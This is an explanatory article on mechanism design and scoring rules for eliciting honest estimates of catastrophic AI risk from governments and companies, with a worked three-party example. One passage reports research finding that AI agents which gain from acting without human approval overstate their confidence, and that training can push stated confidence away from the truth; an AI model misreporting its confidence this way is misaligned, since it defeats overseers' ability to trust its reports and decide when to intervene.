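# Mechanisms for Eliciting Honest Beliefs about Catastrophic AI Risk

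## How a stated risk estimate can set a safety contribution

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause harm on the scale of whole societies, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Governments and AI companies can lower that chance by spending on safety. They can test models before release, guard them against theft, or hold back development they cannot yet control. Such effort is largely a public good, meaning it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. If one country's spending makes a catastrophe less likely, its neighbours are safer too.

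Someone has to decide how much safety effort to make and who supplies it. In most public-good problems, the parties differ in how much they want the good. With AI, they also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A natural way to share the cost is to ask each party how large it thinks the risk is and charge more to those who give higher estimates. This is arguably fair because, if two parties have equally much to lose, one that sees a 15% risk expects three times as much benefit from protection as one that sees a 5% risk.

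Each party's stated risk estimate determines how much it pays, which gives it a reason to misstate that estimate. The economist Paul Samuelson described the general problem in 1954, in a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) quotes: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Samuelson conjectured that no method of allocating resources could ensure an efficient level of public goods. Economists in mechanism design, which Leonid Hurwicz founded in 1960, look for rules under which parties profit most by reporting truthfully.

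### Belief, stake, evidence and statement

A government's public statement that "we put the risk at 5%" may reflect its belief, its private evidence and its stake in the decision. Its belief is the probability it actually holds. Its private evidence is what it knows and others do not, such as the unpublished test results of a company on its territory. Its stake is what it gains or loses from the decision its report influences, apart from any payment for accuracy. A cost-sharing rule can be based only on the public statement.

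Parties with the same beliefs can have different stakes. An AI company that leads the market loses more from a pause than one that trails, so the two may both believe in a 10% risk and want opposite policies. Differences in beliefs and stakes can also offset each other. A party that sees a 5% risk of losing 1,200 units has the same expected loss, 60, as a party that sees a 15% risk of losing 400. If the parties report only what safety is worth to them, their reports will not distinguish these two cases. That may not matter for dividing a bill, but it matters a good deal for learning what the parties think the probability is.

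Honesty here means reporting one's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. In meteorology, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, from quality, the match between the forecast and what happened, and value, the benefit to people who act on the forecast. Consistency is the hardest to observe. Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared forecasts with observations and said they could not determine anything about consistency from their data. A record of forecasts and outcomes does not contain the judgement behind each forecast, so a rule that aims at honesty has to work through incentives and cannot simply inspect the reports.

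Some critics think eliciting these beliefs is misguided because they are too unreliable to be useful. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters of human extinction by AI have no sufficiently similar past events to reason from and no theory from which to derive a probability, so their estimates are guesses expressed as numbers. It also argues that a good track record would not make these estimates reliable. It gives the example of a forecaster who knows every true probability but never states one below 1%. Showing from the record that this forecaster is worse than one who always states the true probability would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and a trillion under another.

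This objection concerns the quality of the estimates, and a mechanism that made every party honest would not answer it, because the estimates would still be guesses. Honesty would remove one source of error, strategic misreporting, from decisions that governments will make in any case. But the objection also bears on honesty itself. The same researchers note that a forecaster's true belief is often a wide range rather than a single value. A ministry whose analysts would accept anything from 1% to 20% can state whichever end of the range costs it less without saying anything it disbelieves, and it is not obvious what an honest report would be in that case.

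### The three-party example

A hypothetical example illustrates the incentives. Parties A, B and C believe that the risk of catastrophe is 15%, 10% and 5% respectively, and each would lose 400 units if it happened. Safety effort of r units costs r and removes a fraction √r/10 of the risk. One unit of effort therefore removes 10% of the risk, 25 units remove half, and 100 units remove all of it, so each further unit achieves less than the one before.

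The structure comes from *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (Baliga and Maskin, 2002), which models communities that share the benefit of cleaner air. In that model, reducing pollution by r costs r and is worth θ√r to a community, where the weight θ measures how much the community cares. Here a party's benefit is its belief × 400 × √r/10. For A, this is 0.15 × 400 × √r/10, or 6√r, so A's weight is 6. The weights of B and C are 4 and 2.

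Effort is efficient when it makes the total benefit minus the cost as large as possible. The total benefit is (6 + 4 + 2)√r = 12√r. Extra effort adds benefit at the rate 6/√r and cost at the rate 1, so net benefit rises until √r = 6, which means r = 36. This level of effort removes 60% of the risk. In general, the efficient effort is the square of the summed weights divided by four, here 12²/4 = 36.

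Without cooperation, each party considers only its own benefit. A, acting alone, maximizes 6√r − r by choosing an effort of 9. B alone would choose 4 and C alone would choose 1, but A's effort already exceeds both, so B and C add nothing. Baliga and Maskin show that, in general, when the weights all differ, only the party with the highest weight contributes.

| Party | Belief | Weight | Benefit at effort 9 | Benefit at effort 36 |
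|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| C | 5% | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| All three | | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| All three, after the cost of effort | | | 27 | 36 |

Without cooperation, effort is a quarter of the efficient level and removes 30% of the risk, when removing 60% would be worthwhile. A also ends up with less than B, because A pays 9 for a benefit of 18 and keeps 9, while B pays nothing and keeps 12. The shortfall grows quickly with the number of parties. If n parties had nearly equal weights, the efficient effort under Baliga and Maskin's formulas would be about n² times what one of them would supply alone.

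In the pollution case, two communities can have different weights that are both correct, because one may suffer more from smoke than the other. In the AI case, the weights of A, B and C contain three different beliefs about the same event, and at most one can be right. An effort of 36 is efficient by the parties' own estimates, and they would also choose it if all three held the average belief of 10%. If they all settled on 5%, the efficient effort would be 9, and at 15% it would be 81. Baliga and Maskin also assume that a community's benefit depends only on its own weight. This assumption fails if C has test results that would change A's mind, because A's benefit then depends on something only C knows.

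### Misreporting in both directions

Suppose first that the three parties adopt the natural rule, under which each states a probability. The rule computes weights from these probabilities, sets the effort that would be efficient if the probabilities were accurate, and splits the cost in proportion to the weights. If everyone is honest, effort is 36 and A, B and C pay 18, 12 and 6. A's benefit is 36, so its net gain is 18.

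If A states 7.5%, half its real belief, while B and C stay honest, A's stated weight falls to 3 and the total to 9. The rule then sets effort at 9²/4 = 20.25 and charges A a third of that, 6.75. Based on its true belief, A still values this protection at 27, so its net benefit is 20.25, which is 2.25 more than it would get by being honest. B and C together lose 4.5, and the effort removes 45% of the risk instead of 60%.

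Suppose instead that the stated probabilities set the effort in the same way but the parties split the cost equally. With honest reports, each party pays 12 and A's net benefit is 24. If A claims a risk of 30%, twice what it believes, effort rises to 81 and each party pays 27. A's benefit is then 54, which leaves it with 27 after paying, 3 more than if it had reported honestly. The other parties pay most of the increase. C values the protection at 18 but pays 27, so it would have been better off with no effort at all.

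Equal cost shares also give C a reason to lie, though C gains by understating the risk. If C states a risk of zero while the others are honest, effort falls to 25 and C pays about 8.3 for a benefit of 10. C wants less effort than is efficient because it receives a sixth of the total benefit but pays a third of the cost. A pays the same third but receives half of the benefit, so it wants more than is efficient. Only B has no reason to lie when the others are honest, because its share of the benefit happens to equal its share of the cost.

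A high public risk estimate is no better evidence of sincerity than a low one unless we know who bears the burden when the estimate rises. A government whose companies lag behind might overstate the risk to win limits that fall mostly on the leader, while the leader has reason to understate it to avoid those limits. Parties can also misstate things other than the risk. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012), in *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, describe how countries in climate negotiations can exaggerate the cost of cutting their emissions because outsiders cannot check the figure. An AI company could likewise exaggerate the cost of a delay.

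### What a mechanism has to achieve

Both of these cost-sharing rules are *mechanisms*, which are rules that turn the parties' reports into a decision and payments. Baliga and Maskin represent a mechanism as a set of possible messages for each party and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In the example, the message is a probability, and the outcome is a level of effort and three contributions. A *contribution* is the money or effort that a party must supply for safety under the mechanism.

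A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each party does best by reporting truthfully. How strongly this holds depends on what a party has to assume about the others. A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the others do, so where honesty is dominant, a government can report its belief without predicting its rivals' reports. Under equal shares, honesty is not dominant for B. If A claims 30%, the effort is already higher than B wants before B reports, so B does best to state zero.

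In a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, each party's strategy is the best one given what that party expects of the others. Honesty can be such an equilibrium without being a dominant strategy, so the designer has more mechanisms to choose from but must make assumptions about the parties' expectations. Baliga and Maskin assume that each party's weight is drawn at random, independently of the others', and that everyone knows the probabilities. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk. Parties form their beliefs partly from the same published tests, so those beliefs will tend to be correlated, and rival governments may have quite different ideas of what the other side thinks.

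If no incentive-compatible way of asking parties for their private information can reach a given result, no other procedure can reach it either, even one with several rounds of bargaining or coded offers. This is the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first stated in 1973 and Roger Myerson later extended. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a designer can instead ask each party directly for its private information, then make the moves that party would have made if its answer were true. Since each party was content with those moves before, it has no reason to lie now. The principle does not rule out other, worse equilibria alongside the good one, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

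Besides eliciting honest reports, a mechanism must satisfy the *participation constraint*, which requires that each party be at least as well off inside the mechanism as outside it. With honest reports and proportional shares, A, B and C keep 18, 12 and 6. Without any cooperation, they would keep 9, 12 and 6. The constraint holds, but B and C gain nothing by joining, and they would do better to stay out if the others would go ahead without them. The mechanism must also satisfy *budget balance*, which requires that payments collected equal payments made, with no outside money and none wasted. Proportional and equal shares both satisfy it, since the three contributions always add up to the cost of the effort.

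Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can at once make honesty a dominant strategy, satisfy the participation constraint and produce a fully efficient result. Later mechanisms differ largely in which of these requirements they relax.

### Whether any rule now works this way

Several recent AI agreements and codes address shared responsibility for safety, but none of their published provisions ties a party's burden to the probability of catastrophe it states. This comparison does not cover California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it cannot rule out such a provision elsewhere in AI law.

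Nine governments and nine companies, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. It assigns responsibility according to each actor's role in the AI ecosystem but sets no cost shares. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. This commitment covers private evidence, so a company could fully honour it without saying how probable it thinks a catastrophe is. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but the call is not binding.

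An organisation with member states would at least need a rule for setting dues. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Neither *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) nor *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) mentions a link between a member's contribution and its view of the risk.

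The European Union comes closest to such a link. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the code the companies themselves estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify. No formula converts these estimates into a sum owed, but a company that states a high probability gives its regulator grounds to ask for more safeguards. The company therefore has some of the same reason to understate the probability that A has under proportional shares.

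## Proper scoring rules, and what happens when the forecaster pays for the forecast

Paying parties for accuracy can discourage them from misstating the risk by making a false statement cost them more than it saves. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment based on a stated probability and the later outcome, whose expected value is highest when the reporter states its true belief. Such rules work well when the reporter has nothing else to gain or lose from its statement. If the reporter must also make a contribution that depends on its statement, honesty may no longer be its most profitable choice, and the payments needed to limit misreporting can exceed the loss from the catastrophe itself.

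### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let r be the stated probability of a catastrophe, and let x be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Under the *quadratic rule*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, the reporter pays b(r − x)², where b sets how much money is at risk. With b = 400, a reporter who states 15% pays 289 units if the catastrophe happens and 9 if it does not. A sponsor can add any fixed sum to these payments without changing which report is best.

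Under this rule, a reporter minimizes its expected loss only by reporting its true belief. If it believes the probability is p and reports r, it expects to lose b[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]. The bracket expands to p − 2pr + r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The report does not affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. In the three-party example, A believes the probability is 15% and expects to lose 51 units if it reports 15%, but 55 if it reports 5%.

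*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, describes an equivalent procedure. The price of a small bet on the event rises from zero, and the reporter buys a bet at each price until it chooses to stop. The price at which it stops is its report. A bet that costs 0.07 and pays 1 is worth buying if the reporter thinks the event's probability is above 7%, so it does best to stop when the price reaches the probability it believes.

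The *logarithmic rule* pays b ln r if the event happens and b ln(1 − r) if it does not. Both amounts are negative or zero, so they are again charges. The expected payment changes with r at the rate b(p − r)/(r(1 − r)), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected payment is again highest when the forecaster reports p.

The logarithmic rule penalizes understating a small probability far more than the quadratic rule does. Suppose a party believes the risk is 1% and states 0.1%. With b = 400, the lie adds about 0.03 units to its expected loss under the quadratic rule and about 5.6 under the logarithmic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a party that states zero and turns out to be wrong owes an infinite amount. Experimenters therefore have to truncate the rule, but Schlag and colleagues point out that the truncated rule is not strictly proper, meaning that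 the truth is no longer the only best report.

### Why every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that under any proper scoring rule, the expected payment G(p) to an honest reporter with belief p is a convex function of p, meaning that its slope never decreases as p rises. Any fixed report earns one amount if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the reporter's belief. Because honesty is optimal under a proper rule, G(p) equals the highest of these lines at every belief p, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

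The argument also works in reverse. A designer can start with any smooth convex curve G and pay a reporter who states r according to the tangent to the curve at r:

- if the event happens, the payment is G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r);
- if it does not happen, the payment is G(r) − rG′(r).

A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so a reporter with belief p can expect at most G(p), and can expect exactly that by reporting p. If the curve has no straight segments, every other report earns less in expectation. The quadratic rule comes from G(p) = −bp(1 − p), and the logarithmic rule from G(p) = b[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

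A lie lowers the reporter's expected score by the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent. For a small lie, this gap is about half the curvature G″ times the square of the lie's size. The quadratic rule has the same curvature, 2b, at every belief. The logarithmic rule has curvature b/(p(1 − p)), which is about 101b at a belief of 1%. Under both rules, halving a small lie cuts the loss to about a quarter, so very small lies lower the expected score very little. This is harmless if the reporter gains nothing from lying, but it matters a good deal if they do.

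### Reporters who dislike risk

The proof above assumes that the reporter cares only about its score and is risk neutral, meaning that it judges an uncertain payment by its average. Schlag and colleagues also assume that the report does not affect the outcome, an assumption that fails if reporting a high risk leads to more safety effort. Somebody must also be able to pay after the event, which is doubtful if the event is a catastrophe.

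*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates how risk aversion alone can make the quadratic rule fail to elicit honest reports. In its example, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 for success and 43.75 for failure, an average of 81.25 given the analyst's belief. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75. Risk aversion tends to pull reports towards 50%, so a party that thinks a catastrophe unlikely would overstate the risk. A high report might then reflect caution about money rather than alarm about AI.

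If the designer knows the reporter's attitude to risk, they can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. Otherwise, they can learn much less. Liu and Saona study reporters whose aversion to risk does not depend on their wealth, and ask which rules make honesty optimal for every degree of aversion. Apart from reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule do this. One ignores the report, and the other pays a fixed bonus if the outcome that the reporter called more likely occurs. With the second kind, the designer would learn nothing useful from A, B and C, who all think a catastrophe less likely than not.

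Paying in lottery tickets avoids this problem. The score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, and anyone who wants the prize wants the highest chance of winning it, however risk averse they are. Governments may also be close to risk neutral about sums that are small relative to their budgets, but the sums needed to offset a contribution are not small.

### The bias from a contribution

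Suppose now that stating a probability r costs the reporter a contribution of k·r. Under the quadratic rule, its expected loss is b(r − p)² + bp(1 − p) + kr. This changes with r at the rate 2b(r − p) + k, which is zero when

r = p − k/(2b).

The party therefore understates its belief by k/(2b), or reports zero if its belief is smaller than this amount. In the rising-price procedure, each further step now carries a surcharge, so the party stops buying before the price reaches its belief. If a higher report brings the party a net gain, k is negative and the party overstates the risk.

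Let the contribution be one unit per percentage point, so k = 100, and let b = 400, equal to each party's loss in a catastrophe. The bias is then 12.5 percentage points, so A states 2.5% instead of 15%. This saves A 12.5 units of contribution and loses it 6.25 units of expected score. B and C believe 10% and 5%, both less than the bias, so they state zero. The average report is below 1%, although the average belief is 10%.

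Keeping the error to one percentage point requires k/(2b) = 0.01, which gives b = 5,000, over twelve times what each party would lose in the catastrophe. If A stated 14% and the catastrophe happened, it would owe about 3,700 units. At this scale, not counting any contribution, A would expect to lose about 638 units from the score, B about 450 and C about 238, so a sponsor would have to compensate them to satisfy the participation constraint. The reports would still not be exactly honest, because k/(2b) is above zero for any finite b.

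*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for AI agents that state their confidence before acting. These agents gain from acting without human approval, so they overstate their confidence. For other smooth rules, the bias is approximately the stake divided by the curvature G″. Under the logarithmic rule, this is kp(1 − p)/b, which is small when p is small. The table shows each party's best report when k = 100.

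| Party | Belief | Quadratic rule, b = 400 | Quadratic rule, b = 5,000 | Logarithmic rule, b = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 2.5% | 14% | 12.3% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 9% | 8.1% |
| C | 5% | 0% | 4% | 4.0% |

The logarithmic rule does better here partly because it puts more money at risk. With the report that is best for A, A would owe about 838 units after a catastrophe, compared with 380 under the quadratic rule with the same b. But A would still report only about 10.2% under a quadratic rule that put 838 units at risk, so the larger stake doesn't fully explain the logarithmic rule's advantage for rare events. Reducing A's error to one point under the logarithmic rule requires a b of about 1,200. A would then owe roughly 2,400 units after a catastrophe, which is still about six times the loss from the catastrophe.

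A flat charge per percentage point is harsher than the cost-sharing rules described earlier, because it assumes that a party loses no protection by reporting a lower risk. Under proportional shares, A's best report was 7.5% when the others were honest. Adding a quadratic score with b = 400 raises it to 11.25%, and b = 2,600 raises it to 14%. Under equal shares, A's best report was 30%, and the score with b = 400 lowers it to 18.75%. These figures assume that reports are scored against the risk before any safety effort, which nobody could observe once the effort had been made.

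### Refunding a known stake

If the designer knows exactly what the reporter gains from each decision, they can remove the bias by subtracting that gain from the reporter's score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works this out for a decision maker who consults an expert with a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if the probability of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to rent it.

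Suppose the forecaster gains 10 units if the mayor rents the hall, the mayor's threshold for renting it is 40%, and she uses a quadratic rule with b = 100. A forecaster who believes 30% loses 1 unit of expected score by stating just over 40%, but gains 10 from the rental. A *compensation rule* deducts 10 units from the score whenever the mayor rents the hall. The forecaster's total payoff is then an ordinary proper score, whatever the decision, so honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. The mayor does not have to reveal her threshold in advance. She can promise to deduct the benefit of whatever she decides, as long as the forecaster can check the decision afterwards.

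A compensation rule may still fail to attract the expert. If the expert expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, taking part and accepting the deduction could leave the expert worse off than staying silent. To prevent this whatever the expert believes the mayor would do, the rule must guarantee the expert at least the value of its favourite decision. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult experts who share their interests, have small stakes, or can be required to answer. Rival governments asked to pay for safety fit none of these descriptions well.

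The difficulty is more basic for contributions, because A's stake is the charge itself and offsetting it means paying back k·r. A would state 15%, pay 15 units and get 15 units back. The report would be honest, but A's net contribution would no longer depend on it. The sponsor could still collect the same fixed fee from everyone, but would no longer be charging more to those who see more risk.

The convex-curve characterization does allow one kind of burden that rises with belief. Adding a straight line to a convex curve leaves it convex, so the sponsor can charge each party k units if the catastrophe happens, whatever that party reported. With k = 100, A expects to pay 15 units, B 10 and C 5. But the money is due only after the catastrophe, and safety effort has to be paid for beforehand.

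### When the stake is private

Governments rarely know each other's stakes exactly. Boutilier shows that if the designer knows each of the expert's payoffs only to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the designer's errors all go in the same direction, for instance because it always uses its lowest estimate. Since a lie of size e lowers the expert's expected score by be² under the quadratic rule, the expert will not lie by more than √(2δ/b), or √(δ/b) in the better case. With b = 400 and payoffs known to within one unit, these limits are about 7 and 5 percentage points, and even the smaller one is as large as C's entire belief.

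*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves that, under quite weak conditions, a mechanism cannot both make exact honesty optimal for every reporter and let its decision depend on the report, however large the payments. The conditions are that the designer asks only for a probability and that, at every belief, the reporter might have either of two different stakes.

The proof compares two reporters, one with a high stake and one with a low stake. If they honestly report the same belief, they face the same payments. As their belief rises, both payoffs therefore change at the same rate, which is the payment if the event happens minus the payment if it does not. The gap between their payoffs must then be the same at every belief. Because their payments are equal, this gap is also the probability that the designer takes the action multiplied by the difference between their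 stakes. That probability must therefore be the same at every belief.

Asking for the forecaster's stake as well as her belief avoids this result. In Cowgill's example, a manager knows the probability p that demand will be high and the private value θ she would get from an expansion. She reports both numbers, and the firm expands if the reports add up to at least one. If the firm expands and demand turns out low, she pays one unit. Her expected gain from an expansion is θ − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when θ + p is above one, so she cannot gain by lying about either number. However, the decision now depends on her stake as well as her belief. The firm must also be able to verify demand after an expansion to collect the payment.

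Joint reporting can be expensive even when the stakes are tiny. Cowgill also considers managers whose stakes lie between −0.005 and 0.005 units. To keep their forecasts honest while using the expansion rule it would choose if it could see those forecasts, the firm has to pay about 0.12 units more on average. That is about half of the 0.25 units it would expect to earn by expanding whenever high demand was more likely. The firm does better with a less accurate rule.

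### How much manipulation a budget can prevent

If exact honesty is out of reach, a designer may still want to know how close to it a given amount of money can get. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2026), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, answer this for a city that is deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. The city asks n experts for the probability of an extreme weather event. It wants to spend what it would if it knew their true beliefs, for example ℓ times their average belief, where ℓ measures how strongly spending responds to that average. Each expert also gains or loses a fixed amount per dollar spent, perhaps because they have ties to a builder or own a house that the barriers would make less valuable. The city does not know these stakes.

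The city may use any rule for turning reports into spending, including one that tries to correct for lies. It may use any strictly proper payment rule, provided the total never exceeds a budget β. Let γ be an upper limit on the sum of the experts' stakes, ignoring their signs. The theorem states that, for every such mechanism, there are beliefs and stakes for which every Bayes–Nash equilibrium misses the target by at least about

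(γ/β) × sensitivity.

The precise version puts a factor of 1/16 in front and applies this simple form when the stakes are small.

Sensitivity measures how much the target depends on beliefs. If the beliefs of k experts change one at a time, each by at most δ, the sizes of the resulting changes in the target add up to some total. Sensitivity is the largest value that the square of this total, divided by δ·k·log(3k), can take for any choice of k, δ and starting beliefs. It is zero only if the target does not depend on beliefs. So if the experts have stakes of their own and the target depends on their beliefs, no finite budget can guarantee the intended decision. This is a worst-case result, and some beliefs may still lead to the intended decision.

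A forecaster who benefits from moving the decision can always gain from a small enough lie. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected score is flat at its peak, the true belief, so a small lie lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the lie. The benefit from moving the decision is proportional to the lie itself, so it exceeds the loss when the lie is small enough. A larger budget for scoring payments shrinks the profitable lies but does not eliminate them.

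When spending is ℓ times the average belief, the bound is proportional to (γ/β) × ℓ²/n, leaving aside a logarithmic factor. The bias formula shows where ℓ²/n comes from:

1. Give each expert a quadratic rule with scale β/n, so that the total never exceeds β.
2. Raising a report from 0 to 1 moves spending by ℓ/n, so an expert with stake c per dollar gains cℓ/n.
3. Dividing this by twice the scale gives a misreport of cℓ/(2β).
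4. Each misreport moves spending by ℓ/n times its size. If all the stakes point the same way, the total effect is (γ/β) × ℓ²/(2n).

Doubling the number of experts halves the distortion if their total stakes stay the same. Adding parties could therefore help if A, B and C were only splitting the cost of the effort. Suppose effort is 360 times their average report, which gives the efficient 36 units if they are honest, and each cares only about its third of the cost. Keeping every report within one point of the party's true belief then takes a budget of 6,000 units, five times the 1,200 they would lose between them in a catastrophe. With nine parties each paying a ninth, a budget of 2,000 would keep effort equally close to the target. But if each new party brings a stake of its own, such as a domestic AI industry that would suffer from a pause, γ grows along with n and adding parties no longer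 reduces the distortion.

Wüthrich and colleagues also construct an *adaptive-payment mechanism* that nearly meets the bound. It uses the target itself as the decision rule and concentrates the payments where a report has the most influence. If there is one expert, and spending rises steadily as the stated risk goes from 5% to 15% but is flat elsewhere, the mechanism penalizes a small lie within that range eleven times as heavily as one outside it. For targets that are linear over some range of beliefs and flat elsewhere, no mechanism can improve on this one's worst case by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts.

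Even a near-optimal mechanism can leave a large error. In a worked version of the flood example, the city plans to spend between 30 and 130 million dollars and has 20 experts and a payment budget of 5 million. If the experts' stakes add up to five cents per dollar spent, the mechanism is only guaranteed to bring the decision within 30 million dollars of its target.

### Why bribes are easier to stop

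The same budget of 5 million can stop all manipulation if the experts have no stakes of their own and the five cents per dollar spent go instead to a construction company that might bribe them. Suppose the company offers the experts bribes totaling c dollars for every dollar the city spends. Under the adaptive-payment mechanism, these bribes raise spending by at most 600c million, which is worth at most 30c million to the company. But the company must pay the bribes on every dollar spent, including the 30 million the city would have spent anyway, so they cost it at least 30c million. No bribe is profitable, so the experts report honestly.

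The budget needed for this falls as the number of experts rises. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that 100 million dollars would be enough with a single expert, 5 million with 20 and 1 million with 100. A briber has to buy influence and can decide that the price is too high, while an expert who owns a waterfront house has an intrinsic stake whether or not anyone would pay to create it. An AI company that pays outside evaluators to play down a risk is like the briber, and spreading the work over many well-paid evaluators could make the bribery unprofitable. A government that must pay a contribution based on its own report has an intrinsic stake, which no budget removes entirely.

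### Thresholds, and reporters with no stake

Many safety rules would have a threshold, such as a duty on any party that believes the risk is at least 10%. Thresholds are especially easy to manipulate when stakes are private. Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the target decision jumps by d at some belief, the worst-case error is at least d/16, however large the budget and however small the stakes.

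A threshold can work better if the designer knows the stake. Lovén and colleagues show that, under the quadratic rule, an overseer can screen AI agents correctly by setting the required confidence far enough above the level it wants to allow for the expected exaggeration. If the threshold triggers a burden, the designer needs to lower it instead. Suppose a duty costs 2 units and should fall on parties that believe the risk is at least 10%, with b = 400. If the threshold is 10%, A can avoid the duty by stating slightly less and lose only 1 unit of expected score, while B can avoid it and lose almost nothing. If the designer lowers the threshold by √(2/400), to about 2.9%, A would lose 5.8 units by avoiding the duty and B would lose exactly 2, so A accepts the duty and B is just willing to. C avoids it by stating just under 2.9% and loses about 0.2, so the duty falls on the right parties even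 though C's report is false.

For small probabilities, this correction soon becomes impossible as the duty's cost rises. Above 4 units, the threshold would have to be below zero, and B could always avoid the duty by reporting zero risk. The correction also requires the duty to cost every party the same known amount, which is unlikely when some governments have large AI industries and others have none.

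A designer also can't rely on detecting lies afterwards. The number of forecasts needed to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, except for reports very close to 0% or 100%. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 380 comparable forecasts with known outcomes are enough to detect a bias of 12.5 percentage points with error rates of 5%. For a bias of one point, the bound gives about 60,000, which is more than anyone will have for AI catastrophes.

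Much of this was known in principle before 2026. Lovén and colleagues trace the basic result to work by the statistician Mark Schervish in 1989: a strictly proper rule is no longer strictly proper once any added reward depends on the report. They add the size of the bias for different rules and the corrected threshold. They also find that, for a broad class of AI systems, common training methods push the stated confidence away from the truth even if the system never reasons about lying. Something similar could happen in a ministry that promotes the analysts whose estimates keep its contributions low.

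One proposed remedy is to have a second system state the confidence, one that sees the same information as the first but gains nothing from approval. An ordinary proper scoring rule then makes its report honest. A national testing institute could fill this role for a government, provided that companies showed it their unpublished results and its funding did not depend on the number it reported.

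## Scoring a forecast when safety effort changes the outcome

Parties state the risk of a catastrophe so that someone will act to lower it, but that action changes the outcome a scoring rule would use to judge their statements. In the three-party example, A believes the risk is 15%, and the efficient effort of 36 units would cut it to 6%. The outcome after that effort is evidence about the reduced risk of 6%, even though A's contribution depends on the original 15%.

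*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections may lead policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. In such cases there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government will run a safety programme if a party puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and the party believes the risk is 20% without the programme and 5% with it. If the party states more than 10%, the programme runs and the risk is 5%. If it states 10% or less, the risk is 20%, so any number it states will be wrong. Under the quadratic rule, it gets the best expected score by stating just over 10%, which is neither of the probabilities it believes.

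When the government's response is more gradual, a correct forecast can exist but still be a poor guide to action. Suppose A, B and C all believed that the risk was 10% before any effort, and jointly forecast the risk that would remain after the government responded to their forecast. Their only accurate forecast would be 6.25%, because the government would then choose about 14 units of effort, which would cut the risk by 37.5%, from 10% to 6.25%. The efficient effort would still be 36 units.

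### Two forecasts and one outcome

The party can instead give a separate forecast for each decision, such as 20% without the programme and 5% with it. Boeken and colleagues show that there is then a correct answer again, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

But the government can only observe one of the two outcomes. If the programme goes ahead and b = 400, the party pays 361 units after a catastrophe and 1 unit otherwise, based on its forecast of 5%. The government never scores the 20% forecast for what would happen without the programme, even though the gap between the two forecasts is the whole case for the programme. The party could have stated 15% or 60% instead of 20% and paid the same, provided the programme still went ahead.

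If everyone agreed on how much the programme lowers the risk, the observed outcome would be enough to score A's forecast, because 6% after a 60% reduction implies 15% before it. Even then, A would have a reason to overstate the risk, and would do so if it cared only about its score. An honest forecaster facing a risk of q expects a charge of bq(1 − q), which falls as a small risk gets smaller, so A can reduce its charge by prompting more safety effort. If A states 35% while B and C are honest, effort rises to 100 units, no risk remains, and A pays nothing, compared with the 22.6 units it would expect to pay if it were honest.

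### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 as a way to use forecasts to choose between options. Traders forecast the result of each option in a separate market, and the decision maker picks the option with the best predicted result. The market for that option pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, and the decision maker cancels the other markets.

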